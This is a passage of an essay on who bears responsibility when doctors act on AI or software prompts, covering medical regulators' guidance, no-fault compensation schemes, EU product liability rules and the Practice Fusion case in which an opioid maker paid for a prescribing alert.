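Professional bodies also hold doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, gives the most detailed guidance in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The Federation expects a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation to be able to give a rationale for it. Following the recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document why.

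A doctor who accepts an algorithm's suggestion has to have a reason ready in case somebody asks, while a doctor who rejects it has to write one down immediately. Each expectation is sensible on its own, but together they make accepting the quicker choice for a doctor who is running late. Asking doctors to record a brief reason for a random sample of acceptances would make the burden more even.

The General Medical Council's standards make British doctors answerable for their decisions, whatever tools they use. *Good medical practice* (2024) also tells doctors to act when inadequate resources or systems put patients at risk, by fixing the problem if they can and raising a concern. The council's guidance on consent adds that doctors should consider raising a concern if lack of time seriously compromises a patient's ability to make an informed decision. A salaried GP could use these rules to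 ask for longer appointments when her practice introduces a new cancer prompt, but she would have to raise the matter with her employer herself.

In October 2025 the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement on AI that calls for a "physician in the loop". Under this principle, a doctor should keep the final say, and AI should support her judgement rather than replace it.

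None of the three bodies can order an employer to give doctors time for checking. The General Medical Council regulates individual doctors, the American federation advises the boards that license them, and the World Medical Association has no legal power over doctors or clinics. An inspector of clinics, such as England's Care Quality Commission, would be better placed to ask whether a practice had given its doctors any time to check a tool as they are supposed to.

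### Compensation without proof of fault

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, propose that patients injured by AI-assisted care receive compensation without having to prove negligence. A patient who sues may have to work out whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer made the mistake, and each can blame the others. If nobody can explain how the software reached its answer, the patient may be unable to prove that anyone was negligent. Under a no-fault scheme, the patient has to show only that the care caused the injury.

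New Zealand has run a broad no-fault compensation scheme since 1974. It covers injuries from medical treatment, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensation. Doctors remain accountable because patients can complain to an independent commissioner, who can investigate their care.

The main attraction of this approach for a hurried clinician is that she could admit to accepting a prompt unchecked without risking a claim for damages. Her practice could then find out how often this happens and why. The approach would also partly answer the ethical objection to blaming her for a decision she could not control.

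Some arguments about fault would remain under no-fault compensation. If a GP misses a cancer, the disease caused the harm, so the scheme has to decide whether proper care would have found it sooner, much as a court would. A scheme that paid every claim from general taxation would also give developers and employers little financial reason to prevent errors. Charging them more when their tools or clinics produce more injuries would restore some of that incentive, but someone would then have to decide which of them had contributed to each injury.

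The EU has had a narrower version of the idea since a 1985 directive made manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they had not been careless. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly applies this rule to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm. The rule would help a patient whose 15% risk appeared as 4% because of a programming error, but not one whose doctor had no time to read an accurate prompt.

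### Alerts that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied patient record software to American doctors, sold influence over its alerts. Its case differs from most disputes about wrong advice, which assume that the developer was at least trying to help the patient. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking payments from an opioid manufacturer in return for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of the manufacturer's drugs. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that covered the payments.

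Purdue paid nearly $1 million, and its marketing staff helped design the alert. It prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included extended-release opioids, the type Purdue sold. These drugs carry a high risk of addiction and overdose, and the alert did not reflect accepted medical guidelines on when to use them. It appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019, or roughly 230,000 times a day.

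According to prosecutors, doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The alert may not have caused the whole difference, because the doctors who saw it may have treated more patients in pain. The comparison also does not show whether doctors who were short of time were easier to influence. But an alert that influences only a few doctors can still do serious damage. If one in every 10,000 appearances had led to an extra prescription, there would have been 23,000 extra prescriptions.

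The FDA's criteria are poorly suited to catching this kind of abuse. Software that matches a patient's record to a list of treatment options can be exempt from device regulation if the doctor can review the basis for the list. The FDA expects recommendations not to omit material information, but its guidance does not address the labelling rules for decision support that a drug company distributes or sponsors.

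A doctor with time to compare the alert with the guidelines might have noticed that it suggested opioids too readily, but she could not have learned from her screen that a drug company had paid for it. Prosecutors uncovered the arrangement by investigating the companies, more than two years after the alert first appeared.
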